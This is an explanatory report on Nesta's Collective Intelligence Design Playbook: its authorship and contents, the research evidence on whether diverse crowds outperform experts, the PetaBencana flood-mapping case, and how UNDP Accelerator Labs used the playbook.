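# Nesta's Collective Intelligence Design Playbook: how it works, who has used it and what supports it

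## What the playbook is and where it came from

The *Collective Intelligence Design Playbook* is a free manual for teams that want to bring people, data and technology together to work on a public problem, such as flooding in a city or the regulation of ride-sharing. Kathy Peach, Aleks Berditchevskaia and Theo Bass wrote it at Nesta, an innovation foundation in the United Kingdom. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) supported the work through its Accelerator Labs, a network of national teams that test new approaches to development. UNDP's website lists the playbook under 9 December 2019.

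*Collective Intelligence Design Playbook*, by Peach, Berditchevskaia and Bass, runs to about 220 pages, many of them sheets for a group to print out and write on. It begins with an introduction to collective intelligence and eight case studies. One is Ramani Huria, a project in which students and residents mapped flood-prone parts of Dar es Salaam, and another is Wefarm, a text-message service through which East African farmers answer one another's questions. The book then presents the design canvas, a one-page planning template, and lists of questions that help a team fill it in. Most of the book consists of 36 activities, made up of worksheets, short guides and six decks of prompt cards, each card covering one method, data source or group of people. Shorter sections at the back cover building a team, quick exercises for meetings, and ways of explaining the idea to newcomers, including the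 Indian folk tale of the blind men and the elephant.

Peach and colleagues wrote the playbook for people they call innovators, who work in international organisations, public institutions, businesses and non-profits. Their four sample readers are a charity's innovation lead, a strategy director in a government ministry, the manager of a smart city programme and a Head of Exploration at the Accelerator Labs. They assume the reader knows other innovation methods and is stuck on a large problem, but is fairly new to collective intelligence. The activities are for teams, with one person acting as facilitator.

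Anyone may copy and adapt the material under a Creative Commons licence (Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike 4.0), provided they credit Nesta, don't use it commercially and release their own version on the same terms. Exceptions include the worksheet for testing prototypes, which Nesta reproduces with permission from the copyright holder, the firm Strategyzer.

### Nesta and its Centre for Collective Intelligence Design

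Nesta began in 1998 as a public body, the National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts, and became an independent charity in 2012. It opened its Centre for Collective Intelligence Design on 17 September 2018, according to Bromford Lab's *Nesta launch The Centre for Collective Intelligence Design*, posted the next day. The Centre was set up to explore how human and machine intelligence could be combined to address social problems. At the launch conference, Nesta collected questions for future research, including how to measure the effectiveness of collective intelligence against other approaches, as Information Today Europe reported in *Man and machine*. The playbook followed fifteen months later, so it gave practical advice in a field that had only recently put that question on its research agenda.

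According to Nesta, Peach directs the Centre and Berditchevskaia is its principal researcher. Bass was a senior researcher on government innovation. The credits also list Geoff Mulgan, then Nesta's chief executive, who had published *Big Mind*, a book on collective intelligence, in 2017. Bas Leurs and Gina Lucarelli of UNDP also helped, as did four people from Liminal, the firm that designed the playbook.

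### What counts as collective intelligence

Peach and colleagues define collective intelligence as what results when people work together, often with technology, and draw on a wider range of information, ideas and insight to tackle a social challenge. The premise is that different people hold different pieces of knowledge, and combining them gives a fuller picture of a problem and how to solve it. They also make the stronger claim that groups of diverse people are collectively smarter than any single individual.

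Their historical examples show how broadly they use the term "collective intelligence". In the early twentieth century, the statistician Francis Galton studied the entries in a competition to guess an animal's weight at a country fair. The guesses varied widely, but their average was within a pound of the correct weight. In the 1990s, the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre let residents debate and vote on how to spend public money. Galton's crowd was estimating a quantity with a correct value, so individual errors could cancel out, whereas Porto Alegre's residents were setting priorities, which can't be checked against a measurement. Evidence that averaging works for estimates is therefore weak support for using a crowd to set priorities.

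The Collective Intelligence Design Playbook acknowledges that none of this is new, but says the technology has changed. The internet lets people pool ideas across great distances, satellites and mobile phones produce new kinds of data, and machine intelligence, its term for AI and related software, can analyse more material than any group could read. The playbook also says the need has grown. It distinguishes complicated technical challenges, such as putting people on the moon, which yield to logical, step-by-step thinking, from complex ones, such as caring for an ageing population, which have many dimensions, keep changing and can't be fixed by any single organisation.

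Peach and colleagues sort projects into three forms, according to what the project connects:

- **Data with data.** VAMPIRE, an early-warning system for drought, combines population figures and household food-security surveys with data on rainfall and the health of vegetation, and maps where people are likely to need the most help.
- **People with people.** In the red balloon challenge, the US defence research agency DARPA placed ten red weather balloons around the United States and challenged entrants to find them all. A team from MIT won by recruiting helpers through online networks and offering them money.
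- **People with data.** In Missing Maps, volunteers at home trace satellite images of poorly mapped areas into OpenStreetMap, a free online map. Local volunteers then add street names and evacuation centres, and humanitarian organisations use the result to plan for disasters.

The first form fits the definition awkwardly. People answered the surveys behind VAMPIRE and analysts join up the datasets, but nobody works together in the ordinary sense. Information that people supply passively, such as transaction records or readings from wearable devices, also counts. This widens the field considerably to include projects whose contributors may hardly know they are contributing.

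Their list of what is *not* collective intelligence has seven entries: closed organisations that ignore outside ideas; autocrats who decide alone; crowds without a common language, which produce noise (they include much of social media here); crowds that are united by dogma and resist new information; markets whose incentives make people short-sighted about risk; using these methods to watch or manipulate participants; and taking data from a crowd while giving nothing back, or failing to act on what the data show.

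Despite the heading, Peach and colleagues introduce these as the opposite of *good* collective intelligence, and the list reads better as a set of standards than as limits on what counts as collective intelligence. A company that harvests phone records and gives nothing back to the phones' owners may well learn something from the combined data, but Peach and colleagues object that it has treated people badly. They turn the same point into one of their four design principles, which Nesta words as "data empowerment, not data extraction". Under this principle, contributors should be able to use what the project produces, and should understand and control what happens to their data.

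### The editions, and the version 2.0 that Nesta asked for

The 2019 edition is marked V.001, and its authors call it a beta. Under the heading "hack this playbook!", they asked readers for corrections, new activities, missing design questions, further prompt cards and completed canvases, and promised contributors a credit in version 2.0. They planned to add more advanced techniques later. States of Change's listing for the *Collective Intelligence Design Playbook* also describes the toolkit as a beta for people to try out and comment on.

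In November 2024, years after the beta, the playbook's landing page still described it as "only Version 1.0" and invited suggestions for the next version. As far as Nesta's site shows, no version 2.0 had been released by August 2026.

Nesta did repackage the first version as a separate activities file, Peach, Berditchevskaia and Bass's *The Collective Intelligence Design Playbook*, with the same credits, licence and version number (V.001). The file contains the canvas, the design questions and all 36 activities, but leaves out the long introduction. It is clearly a shortened copy rather than a revision, because its getting-started page still directs readers to the full book's page numbers for the four sets of design questions (52, 56, 60 and 64), although in the file they begin on pages 8, 12, 16 and 20.

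The introductory chapters are now web pages, which Nesta has lightly updated. It has added notes that three of the examples are no longer active: Haze Gazer, a crisis-mapping tool; Public Lab, an environmental monitoring community; and ET CityBrain, a traffic system in several Asian cities. It also says that AIME, a service that predicts dengue outbreaks, is now called Hayat. The definition, the three forms, the list of exclusions and the account of what machine intelligence can do have not changed since 2019, so a reader in 2026 gets a description of AI from before the spread of large language models.

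### Nesta's other guides, and where the tools came from

Nesta had been writing manuals for practitioners for some years before the playbook. Its DIY (Development Impact and You) Toolkit of 2014 is a set of worksheets for people in development work. *Designing for Public Services*, which Nesta produced with the design firm IDEO a few years before the playbook, introduces civil servants to design methods. The *Playbook for Innovation Learning* (2018) is for people who teach innovation. The *Compendium of Innovation Methods* (2019) describes a range of methods for readers to choose from, and Peach and colleagues refer teams to it when another approach might suit their problem better. States of Change, which Nesta started in 2017, is a community of practice that runs workshops and projects with governments and has its own tools.

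The collective intelligence playbook has a narrower subject than these but covers more of a project, taking one family of methods from defining the problem to using the results. The Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI) at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes it in an online catalogue of toolkits for public servants.

The playbook's authors say they created some of its tools and took or adapted many others from toolkits they admired. They promise a reference on every borrowed tool. Of the 36 activities, 22 have a line naming a source.

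| Design stage | From Nesta's own toolkits | From outside Nesta | No source named |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Define challenge | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B. Gather data, information and ideas | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C. Mobilise people | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| D. Connect and interpret | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| E. Create change | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **5** | **17** | **14** |

The DIY Toolkit supplied two of the five Nesta tools, the worksheet for defining a challenge (A1) and the one for setting out a theory of change (E4), which is the steps by which a project expects to have its effect. The solutions map (B7) and the stakeholder map (A3) came from States of Change, and the stakeholder map also draws on a tool from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. The fifth tool, a guide to visualising what citizens contribute (D6), is adapted from *Smarter Select Committees*, a Nesta publication on parliamentary committees. None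 of the source lines mentions the *Compendium*, *Designing for Public Services* or the *Playbook for Innovation Learning*.

The playbook's outside sources are varied. The data ethics worksheet (B4) is the Open Data Institute's Data Ethics Canvas. The nine-step scale for solutions to social problems (B6), which runs from basic research to proven use at scale, is based on NASA's nine technology readiness levels, which rate how mature a technology is. The innovation consultancy 100%Open provided the basis for the activities on moderating an online crowd (D3), making prototypes (E2) and drawing up collaboration agreements (E5). Most of the guides to group discussion come from organisations with long experience of it, including the Canadian Institute of Cultural Affairs and Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund. The playbook follows some originals more closely than others. It describes two activities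 as adaptations and five as "inspired by" something else, and simply names the source for the other fifteen.

By the playbook's own rule, the 14 activities without a source line should be new. Six are the decks of prompt cards. The other eight are the issue map (A2), data mapping (B1), the solutions brief (B5), unique perspectives (C1), the engagement plan (C3), incentives and retention (C5), overcoming biases (D2) and data flow (D4). "New" probably has to be read loosely, though, because for two of them Nesta wrote a new worksheet around an existing method. The playbook calls the exercise on biases a world café, an established format in which small groups rotate between tables or flipcharts. The issue map sorts causes under political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal headings, which strategy workshops had used for decades.

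Eight of the fourteen new ones fall in the two stages on gathering data and mobilising people, where a team works out what information it lacks and who might supply it. Peach and colleagues mostly used existing material from facilitators and designers for running a discussion, reaching a group decision and testing a prototype.

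## Deciding whether to use it and drawing up a design

Before a team opens these worksheets, Peach and colleagues ask it to work through a one-page flowchart to check whether collective intelligence suits the problem and whether the organisation is ready for it. If the team meets all six of the flowchart's conditions, it goes on to the design. Otherwise, it gets advice on what to do instead.

| Condition | Advice to a team that doesn't meet it |
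|---|---|
| The problem is complex | Consider another innovation method, such as those in Nesta's *Compendium* |
| The team has done some desk research and talked to a few people who know the issue | Check that the information, or a solution, doesn't already exist |
| The issue is genuinely open to revision | Wider input may not be the best course if nothing can change |
| The team can engage people properly and give them feedback and benefits in return | Get ready first, because working with communities takes time, skill and effort |
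| The team can manage data | Build the capability, find partners, or use the playbook's short group exercises |
| The organisation will respond to new insights, even unconventional ones or ones from unofficial sources | Consider consulting recognised experts |

The condition about openness matters most to participants. If a ministry has already settled its policy, a consultation wastes their time because it can't change anything. The advice on the last condition is odder, since experts can also report unwelcome findings. It makes sense only for an organisation that distrusts amateurs and unofficial data but would listen to the same finding from an expert.

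The flowchart's conditions are also loose. Peach and colleagues set no thresholds, so a keen team can decide that it meets every one. Elsewhere, they say collective intelligence may help even when proven solutions already exist or one group of experts has all the relevant knowledge. They give the example of heart surgeons in the UK and parts of India, whose performance improved sharply once they shared their methods and regularly reviewed survival data.

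### Choosing a purpose

The team then picks one of four purposes, which determines the questions and activities it will use. Peach and colleagues match each purpose to the kind of complaint a team is likely to start with.

| Purpose | Complaint | Usual features | Typical outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand problems | Our information is poor or out of date, or we need to anticipate what's coming | Several kinds of data combined, some of them novel, such as light readings as a stand-in for GDP; often reports from the public | Live dashboard, detailed local map, predictive model, early warnings |
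| Seek solutions | We understand the problem but don't know how to tackle it, or what we're doing isn't working | Searches of the research literature, contact with others working on the issue, open invitations to innovators | Prioritised list of solutions, prototypes |
| Decide and act | We want to share ownership of a decision, or we need others to act with us | Discussion among people who are affected or knowledgeable, sometimes with voting | Ranked proposals, a clear majority or consensus view, agreed next steps |
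| Learn and adapt | We want to know if our project is working, or to pass on what works | Data that the public supplies, combined datasets, open stores of data and tools | Shared results of experiments, open-source designs, knowledge hubs |

The purposes have no fixed order, and a project can combine them. Regen Network, which pays farmers for improving ecosystems, combines all four. Satellites, sensors and people on the ground record the state of the land, and experts decide which improvements each ecosystem needs. Farmers try new methods and use the incoming data to see which ones are working.

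Peach and colleagues advise beginners to design for one purpose and add others over time. They don't argue the point at length, but the workload is a good reason, since they list 23 questions for understanding a problem, 20 for seeking solutions and 22 for making a decision. A second purpose may also need a second crowd, because people who can report a flooded street can't necessarily design a drain. Public Lab, the environmental monitoring community, grew in the way they recommend, starting with 100 volunteers who mapped the Gulf oil spill and later building a collection of do-it-yourself monitoring tools for other groups.

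### Four design principles

Four principles apply whatever the purpose. Nesta compares them to a compass rather than a roadmap:

1. Involve a diverse range of people, with different experiences and ways of solving problems.
2. Let people contribute independently and freely, so that loud voices and groupthink don't decide the result.
3. Combine different types of data, including real-time sources, indirect indicators and input from those closest to the problem.
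4. Empower the people who supply data, as opposed to just extracting it from them.

UNDP's *What is Collective Intelligence?* restates these ideas and adds that practitioners should be mindful of power relations. It describes data empowerment as letting people use data to claim their rights or hold governments to account. It traces these values to participatory work with local communities in the 1990s.

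Data empowerment is mainly about how to treat people, but the advice on diversity and independence depends on claims about how well groups perform. Researchers have tested those claims.

### Does diversity beat expertise?

Peach and colleagues write that diverse groups "often outperform groups of like-minded experts and the brightest individuals too". They cite no study alongside the claim, but it closely resembles the conclusion of a well-known theoretical paper, Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004).

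In a computer simulation, Hong and Page placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Simulated agents searched for high values, each with its own rule, such as "look 3, then 7, then 12 places ahead, and move if the value is higher". A team worked as a relay, with each agent starting where the last one had got stuck. In one set of runs, teams of ten agents picked at random reached an average value of about 94.5, and teams of the ten best individual searchers reached about 92.6. The best searchers had similar rules, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

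They also proved that a large enough group of solvers drawn at random will beat an equally large group of the best individuals, provided the best come from a big enough pool. They assumed that no solver always finds the best answer alone, but that wherever one gets stuck, some other solver can make progress.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised both the theorem and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). In her view, the theorem's assumptions nearly contain its conclusion. Under those assumptions, the random group always includes someone who can make progress when the others are stuck, while the "best" group, as the pool it is drawn from grows, ends up as copies of a single solver who gets stuck. She argued that the simulation showed only that randomness can help a search. Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that differences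 between the agents' rules explain the simulated result.

That reply doesn't answer Thompson's point about the theorem, and the simulation has a further problem. When values are random, doing well on one circle doesn't help an agent on the next, so the "best" agents aren't experts in any ordinary sense. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues made the landscape smoother in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), so that neighbouring points had similar values and skill carried over between problems. Teams of the best performers could then beat the random teams.

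For numerical estimates, a simple identity that Page popularised in *The Difference* (2007) shows what is at stake:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their guesses

Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their average squared error is 650 and the variance of their guesses is 625, so the squared error of their average, 105, is only 25. The diversity of their guesses offsets most of their individual error. But two experts who guess 98 and 104 have an average of 101, with a squared error of 1. Their guesses vary far less, but their average is closer because each of them was nearly right. Adding different people helps only if it increases the variance by more than it increases the average squared error.

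Experiments with real groups give less clear-cut results. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues studied 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounted for over 40% of the variation in their scores. The factor correlated only weakly with members' average or highest intelligence. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions and took turns speaking more equally.

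Two later papers disputed this. *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Credé and Howardson, 2017) re-analysed earlier data and found the evidence for a general factor weak. *Smart Groups of Smart People* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) reported that members' own IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups. *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl, Woolley and colleagues, 2021) then pooled 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, and the way a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. This is by far the largest of the studies, though it shares authors with the original. All of them examine what makes one group better than another, and none compares a diverse group with specialists in the specialists' own field.

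Forecasting research comes closer to that comparison, and it supports selection. In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), Barbara Mellers, Eric Stone and colleagues report that teams formed from the top 2% of participants in a tournament on forecasting world events were more accurate than ordinary teams.

So "often" is too strong. Diverse groups can beat experts when each member knows something useful and the group has a way to combine that knowledge. When a team can identify people with a good record on the same kind of question, it should probably give them more weight. There is also an argument for diversity that this research doesn't address. In a dispute over ride-sharing rules, drivers and passengers should take part because the rules will affect them, whether or not their participation improves the answer.

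### Independent judgement

The second principle has better support, with an important qualification. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions about Swiss geography and crime. Each student estimated each answer five times. Some saw no one else's answers, while others saw the group's average or everyone's estimates. Among the students who saw this information, estimates converged and confidence rose, but the group got no closer to the truth.

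*Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, 2017) reports a different result from 1,360 people online. In groups of 40, people made an estimate and then revised it twice after seeing others' estimates. Where everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate, because people with worse estimates revised them more. Where one person was connected to everybody, the group's average moved towards that person's estimate, which helped only if that was also towards the correct answer.

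Discussion can help too. Joaquin Navajas, Tamara Niella and colleagues had a live audience of 5,180 answer general-knowledge questions, first alone and then in groups of five. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018), they reported that averaging the agreed answers of just four groups was more accurate than averaging the whole crowd's initial answers.

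It makes sense for a team using the playbook to collect everyone's views privately before they talk, and not to centre the discussion on the boss's opinion. If people worked independently throughout, they would miss whatever they could learn from one another. The caveat about Galton's crowd also applies here, because all these questions had correct answers.

### The canvas and its questions

After choosing a purpose, and with the principles in mind, the team fills in the design canvas, working in order through a box for each of the five design stages. Peach and colleagues expect later answers to change earlier ones, so they tell teams to pause and revise. A team with only a day should use two or three activities alongside the canvas and questions, and a team with a week can do more.

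Each purpose comes with a sample canvas. The one for understanding problems describes PetaBencana ("disaster map" in Indonesian), an online map of floods in Jakarta. When the playbook came out, the system automatically replied to anyone in the city who tweeted the word *banjir* (flood) and tagged the project's account, with a request for a photo with the location attached. It then combined the confirmed reports with official data on a live map. The table shortens the 23 questions and puts the sample answers beside them.

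| Box | Questions | PetaBencana's sample answers |
|---|---|---|
| A. Define challenge | 1. What is the issue? 2. Who does it affect? 3. What change do we want? 4. What is our timeframe? 5. What are our constraints? | Floods disrupt daily life in Jakarta, from traffic to schools. Residents and the disaster agency need to know where the water is so they can respond. |
| B. Gather data, information and ideas | 6. What do we need to know? 7. What data might help? 8. How will we collect it? 9. Are there ethical issues? | The place, severity and time of flooding, from Twitter and official data. The project searches for flood tweets, takes reports sent to its account and shares data with the government disaster agency. |
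| C. Mobilise people | 10. Who could help? 11. What do we want them to do? 12. How will we reach them? 13. What might motivate them? | Residents of Jakarta, who already help one another by posting about floods. |
| D. Connect and interpret | 14. How will people interact? 15. How will everyone get a chance to contribute? 16. How will we store and process the data? 17. How will we make sense of it? 18. What biases might it have? | Residents submit and verify reports with geotagged photos. An open-source program, CogniCity, processes them for a live map. |
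| E. Create change | 19. Who needs to act, and how? 20. What do they need to see or know? 21. How will we open the data to citizens? 22. How will we give participants feedback? 23. How will we know we're on track? | The national disaster agency decides what to deal with first, so the software must fit its procedures. Residents get a website and an app. |

Question 15 differs between the playbook's numbered list and its printed canvas. In the list, it is about giving everyone a chance to contribute. On the canvas, Peach and colleagues ask how people can contribute "independently and freely". A team could satisfy either version without the other. For example, a meeting where everybody speaks in turn gives each person a chance, but the later speakers have heard the earlier ones, so their contributions may not be independent.

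The sample leaves eight of the 23 questions unanswered: timeframe, constraints, ethics, how to reach people, fair or independent contribution, bias, feedback to participants, and how to tell whether the project is on track. Peach and colleagues warn that the sample isn't exhaustive, and their description of the automatic reply covers how to reach people. Even so, a beginner who copies the sample will learn to write down the data source and the software but skip the questions about what could go wrong. The ethics question had an obvious answer, since a geotagged photo of a flooded house can show where someone lives. The sample canvas also misspells the search term, *banjir*.

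Published evidence also answered the bias question. *Social-media and newspaper reports reveal large-scale meteorological drivers of floods on Sumatra* compared floods identified from tweets with those in local newspapers and in the national disaster agency's records. The three sources agreed for most of the island, but in Aceh and Bengkulu, Twitter showed only about a third as many floods as the other two. Those regions are far from Jakarta, where Twitter use may well be heavier. A flood map built on tweets could miss floods in areas where few people tweet.

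PetaBencana also predates the canvas. According to X (formerly Twitter), it began in 2013 as a joint research project of the University of Wollongong and Jakarta's disaster agency. Peach and colleagues filled in the canvas for a project that was already working, so its success is not evidence that using the canvas leads to a good design.

### What became of PetaBencana

The basic idea had worked before the playbook appeared. In the 2014–15 monsoon season, the project's forerunner, PetaJakarta, narrowed more than 100,000 flood-related Twitter conversations to 1,000 mapped flood sites, according to National Geographic. KrASIA's *Data from Twitter provides new ways to mitigate disasters* reported that people opened the map over 259,000 times when the water was at its highest during the Jakarta floods of January 2020. Indonesian government agencies also check the flood reports and use them to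 coordinate their emergency response, according to ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

The project's weak point was its dependence on Twitter's API, the channel through which outside software reads and posts tweets. In early 2021 the project entered a data partnership with the company. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and cut about half its staff, the project's director, Nashin Mahtani, told Context that her team was "planning for the worst" (*Twitter sleuths and disaster mappers look for a backup plan*). The project was already taking reports through Facebook, Telegram and Viber, and was preparing to add WhatsApp and Instagram.

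Her caution was reasonable. In February 2023 Twitter announced charges for API access, which would have cost the operator of a Japanese earthquake bot $1,200 a year (Fortune, 2023). Twitter then offered free access to accounts that sent fewer than 1,500 tweets a month, but only for posting, which would be little use to a project that has to read what residents write. Twitter also cut off automated accounts belonging to US weather and transit services and restored only some, according to Gizmodo.

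PetaBencana launched its chatbot on WhatsApp in early 2023, and in 2025 the bot was running on WhatsApp, Telegram, Facebook and Twitter, according to Peta Bencana's *PetaBencana.id wins first place at the 2025 Safe Steps D-Tech Awards* (2025) and the foundation's other news posts. So the project kept some access to Twitter, and Peta Bencana still describes the system as detecting disaster posts on social media and contacting the people who wrote them. It is unclear whether the system can search Twitter as widely as it could in 2021. WhatsApp messages are private, so the bot can't pick up a passing remark there about a flooded road. A team filling in the "constraints" line in 2019 might have noted that one company controlled its main source of data.

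The project has also grown well beyond what the sample canvas describes. It now covers earthquakes, fires, volcanic eruptions and other hazards across Indonesia, and a sister map has run in the Philippines since 2020. Its developers have rewritten over 95% of CogniCity and renamed it Siti OSS. In July 2024 they added free disaster alerts and sent 24,535 of them in the first five months. A newer service matches people who need help after a disaster with people who can offer it.

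It is hard to tell how many people use Peta Bencana. The organisation claims over 200 million users across the region. Its review of 2023 counted 171,972,349 "users engaged", but the same post gives almost exactly that number, 171 million, as the total of internet users in Indonesia, so "engaged" can hardly mean that each of them opened the map. Accounts also differ on a September 2022 campaign that invited people to practise reporting by posting selfies. Peta Bencana says 25 million Indonesians engaged with it, while Context reported that 25 million had uploaded selfies. Counts of actual reports are far smaller. During a super typhoon in 2024, the Philippine map received just over 300 reports in 36 hours, which may be enough for rescuers if they come from streets where people need help.

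## Who has used it and what is known of the results

The projects that Peach and colleagues describe in the playbook, including PetaBencana, were already running when they wrote it, so none of them resulted from it. Since then, some organisations have listed the playbook, at least one event has taught it, and a group of UNDP teams has designed projects with it. The strongest evidence would come from a project that used the playbook and then measured whether the problem got better, but nobody appears to have published one.

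### Listings and a talk in Singapore

The OECD observatory's catalogue lists the playbook among its design toolkits, next to guides from IDEO and Stanford. The Swedish Association of Local Authorities and Regions hosts a copy of the PDF. States of Change lists it too, but Nesta started that group, so its listing is hardly an outside endorsement. A listing shows that somebody thought the playbook worth sharing, but it isn't evidence that anyone, in a Swedish municipality for example, has used it.

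Nesta doesn't seem to have released download figures, which would at least indicate how far the playbook has spread. There is also no sign of a published translation, and UNDP's website offers the file only in English. The worksheets are meant for groups, so teams in Bolivia or Mozambique presumably had to translate them or use them only with colleagues who read English.

The clearest example of the playbook being taught outside the UN is a session in Singapore on 5 September 2024, part of a conference series run by two research centres and the Tote Board. Tay (2024), in *Learning Journey on How to Design Systems that Harness Collective Intelligence*, reports that Nesta's Peter Baeck introduced the playbook and encouraged the audience to use it. A local academic asked him when a project needs deliberation and when adding up people's opinions is enough. In line with the purposes set out in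 the playbook, he answered that deliberation suits decisions, crowdsourcing and citizen science suit understanding a problem, and a project can mix the two. Tay calls the playbook "reliable" but offers no evidence, and doesn't report that anyone there later used it to design a project.

### The UNDP Accelerator Labs

UNDP launched the Accelerator Labs in January 2019, with ethnographers, data scientists and social innovation teams in 78 countries. The network grew to 91 labs covering 115 countries, and over six years it worked with more than 2,500 partners, according to UNDP's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Germany and Qatar were its founding investors.

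The labs helped make the playbook before they used it. Around 370 UNDP staff from 72 countries tested its tools over nearly eight months, according to Nesta's *Codifying collective intelligence with UNDP*. Nesta doesn't say what the testers struggled with or what it changed as a result. It planned to include the labs' later experience in the revised edition, which it then expected to publish in early 2021.

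In May 2021 Nesta and UNDP published *Collective Intelligence for Sustainable Development*, which contains 13 case studies from the labs' first full year. Every lab had received a basic introduction to collective intelligence and a playbook of tools, evidently this one or an early version of it. The case studies describe what the labs did but don't record any team using the canvas, cards or worksheets, so they are weaker evidence for the playbook than documented use would be.

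In one project in Da Nang, Viet Nam, the lab studied how informal waste workers, mostly women, contribute to recycling. It struggled to recruit them until it offered small payments and held interviews at the collection centres where they took their breaks. Nine of the 80 workers it dealt with agreed to have GPS trackers on their bicycles. The lab produced 39 maps of their routes, marking 165 dumpsites and 56 larger waste collectors. The lab found that the workers cover alleys and roadsides that the municipal service misses. UNDP's climate unit used the data in its work with women's unions on how to bring these workers into the official system.

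In Mwanza, Tanzania, ten students spent two weeks labelling satellite images of one ward. They mapped over 26,000 features, including buildings that officials had never registered. The city's water and sanitation authority was using the map to add waste collection points in informal settlements. This is among the best results in the collection, because a public body acted on the data. But Nesta doesn't report how many collection points the authority added or whether less waste ended up in the streets.

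The cases probably make the labs look more successful than they were. A Nesta researcher found them through the labs' own blogs and an internal UNDP platform, then interviewed lab staff, and teams are less likely to blog about failed projects. Even so, Nesta says that many of the projects had no clear path to adoption, and it advises labs to find a sponsor in government or UNDP from the start. It also found that the most successful projects had local non-profit partners who already knew the methods, and that staff learned new skills fairly quickly once they had an institutional mandate. If so, partners and a mandate may have contributed more to the results than any manual did.

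A companion report of the same title, by Peach, Berditchevskaia and colleagues (2021), looked at the wider field. It drew on 277 case studies across all 17 of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Collective Intelligence for Sustainable Development*. These cases fit the playbook's definition of collective intelligence, but that doesn't mean the people involved used the playbook.

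### Fifteen labs that did use it

The best record of teams designing with the playbook comes from a 12-month programme on climate change, which followed an earlier one on waste. Nesta trained 15 labs from countries including Bolivia, Fiji, Kenya and Togo. Nesta's *Collective intelligence research and design studio for climate action* set out four phases: research a local problem, develop ideas, build and pilot a prototype, and evaluate its effect on communities and decision makers.

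The playbook's role was clearest in the second phase. Nesta's *The Design Studio programme* describes a one-week workshop in which teams used the playbook's prompt cards and canvas to turn their research into a prototype. The teams had already spent time with the communities. In Mozambique, the team had asked people to photograph how floods affected them. One photo of a pigsty puzzled the team until it learned that the household had switched from chickens to pigs because pigs can swim.

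Nesta's *Five examples of how collective intelligence can help us address climate change* gives the fullest account of what the teams built.

| Lab | What the team made | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | Rain and humidity sensors for farmers, with a shared data platform | Farmers, agronomists and officials can see the readings, and experts advise farmers |
| Maldives | A map of one island's hazards and vulnerable places | Disaster management plans |
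| Bolivia | Workshops with representatives of 16 Indigenous communities, then a survey to rank priorities | Under consideration as a standard part of national planning |
| Panama | A flood-reporting chatbot and map | Residents, agencies and first responders receive the reports |
| Kenya | A platform combining volunteers' data on water infrastructure with existing datasets | Political decisions, and citizens' campaigns for water projects |

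The Guatemala team changed its design after trying several kinds of sensor. It had set out to measure water availability, but farmers cared most about soil humidity, because that told them when to irrigate. The Panama team used the playbook and built on CogniCity, the software behind PetaBencana, which is the project in the playbook's sample canvas.

Nearly 90% of participants said they would recommend the programme to colleagues. They were rating a year of workshops, mentoring and contact with other teams, and the playbook was only one part of it. Despite the planned fourth phase, Nesta's accounts give no before-and-after figures for flood losses, crop yields or access to water. UNDP could also have compared the participating labs with the dozens outside the programme, but no such comparison seems to have been published. Columbia SIPA's *UNDP Accelerator Labs Partnership Perception Analysis*,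 which surveyed partners about the labs and not the playbook, found that 84% of respondents had a "very favorable" view of the labs. Partners also wanted more help with scaling up promising solutions.

Alongside the programme, Nesta and UNDP studied more than 100 climate projects in 45 countries. *UNTAPPED* (Berditchevskaia, Albert and colleagues, 2024) reports that about three-quarters dealt with adapting to climate change, and far fewer with cutting emissions. Projects were already helping to fill gaps in data, get more people to act and bring in marginalised groups. But there were few examples in the Global South of people using these methods to settle conflicting views and reach a decision. Likewise, four of the five projects in the table collect or combine data, and only Bolivia's centres on deliberation.

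Berditchevskaia and colleagues also concluded that impact depends on keeping volunteers involved, collecting data that fills a known gap, and getting policymakers to act on it. The canvas includes questions on all three. A team can achieve the first two largely by its own efforts, but the third depends on policymakers who may never have seen the canvas.

Nesta says practitioners use the playbook "around the world". This is literally true, since the 15 labs worked in Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Pacific. But they all belonged to UNDP, which had supported the playbook, and Nesta trained them to use it. UNDP's *Collective Intelligence can help drive climate action, reveals new research* (2024) contains the same statement, but in a paragraph describing Nesta's Centre, so it isn't independent confirmation. Other teams may well have used the playbook without telling anyone, but there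 is no documented case of a team with no link to Nesta or UNDP using it to complete a project.

### Do toolkits change practice?

No academic study seems to have tested or criticised the playbook, but research on similar materials gives some idea of what to expect. *Supporting novice designers design of digital touch* examined a card toolkit for designing technology that involves touch. The cards worked best when groups of four or five drew them at random, took quick turns and acted out their ideas. Under those conditions, people came up with ideas spontaneously and didn't overthink them. *Supporting Remote Social Robot Design Collaboration with Online Canvases* found that a well-structured canvas helps with planning and generating ideas, and keeps every phase of a project documented in one place. It also recommends testing a canvas for usability before giving it to participants.

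Both findings cover only the time when people are using the materials. They support the playbook's prompt cards and canvas as workshop aids, but don't show whether anyone works differently a month later.

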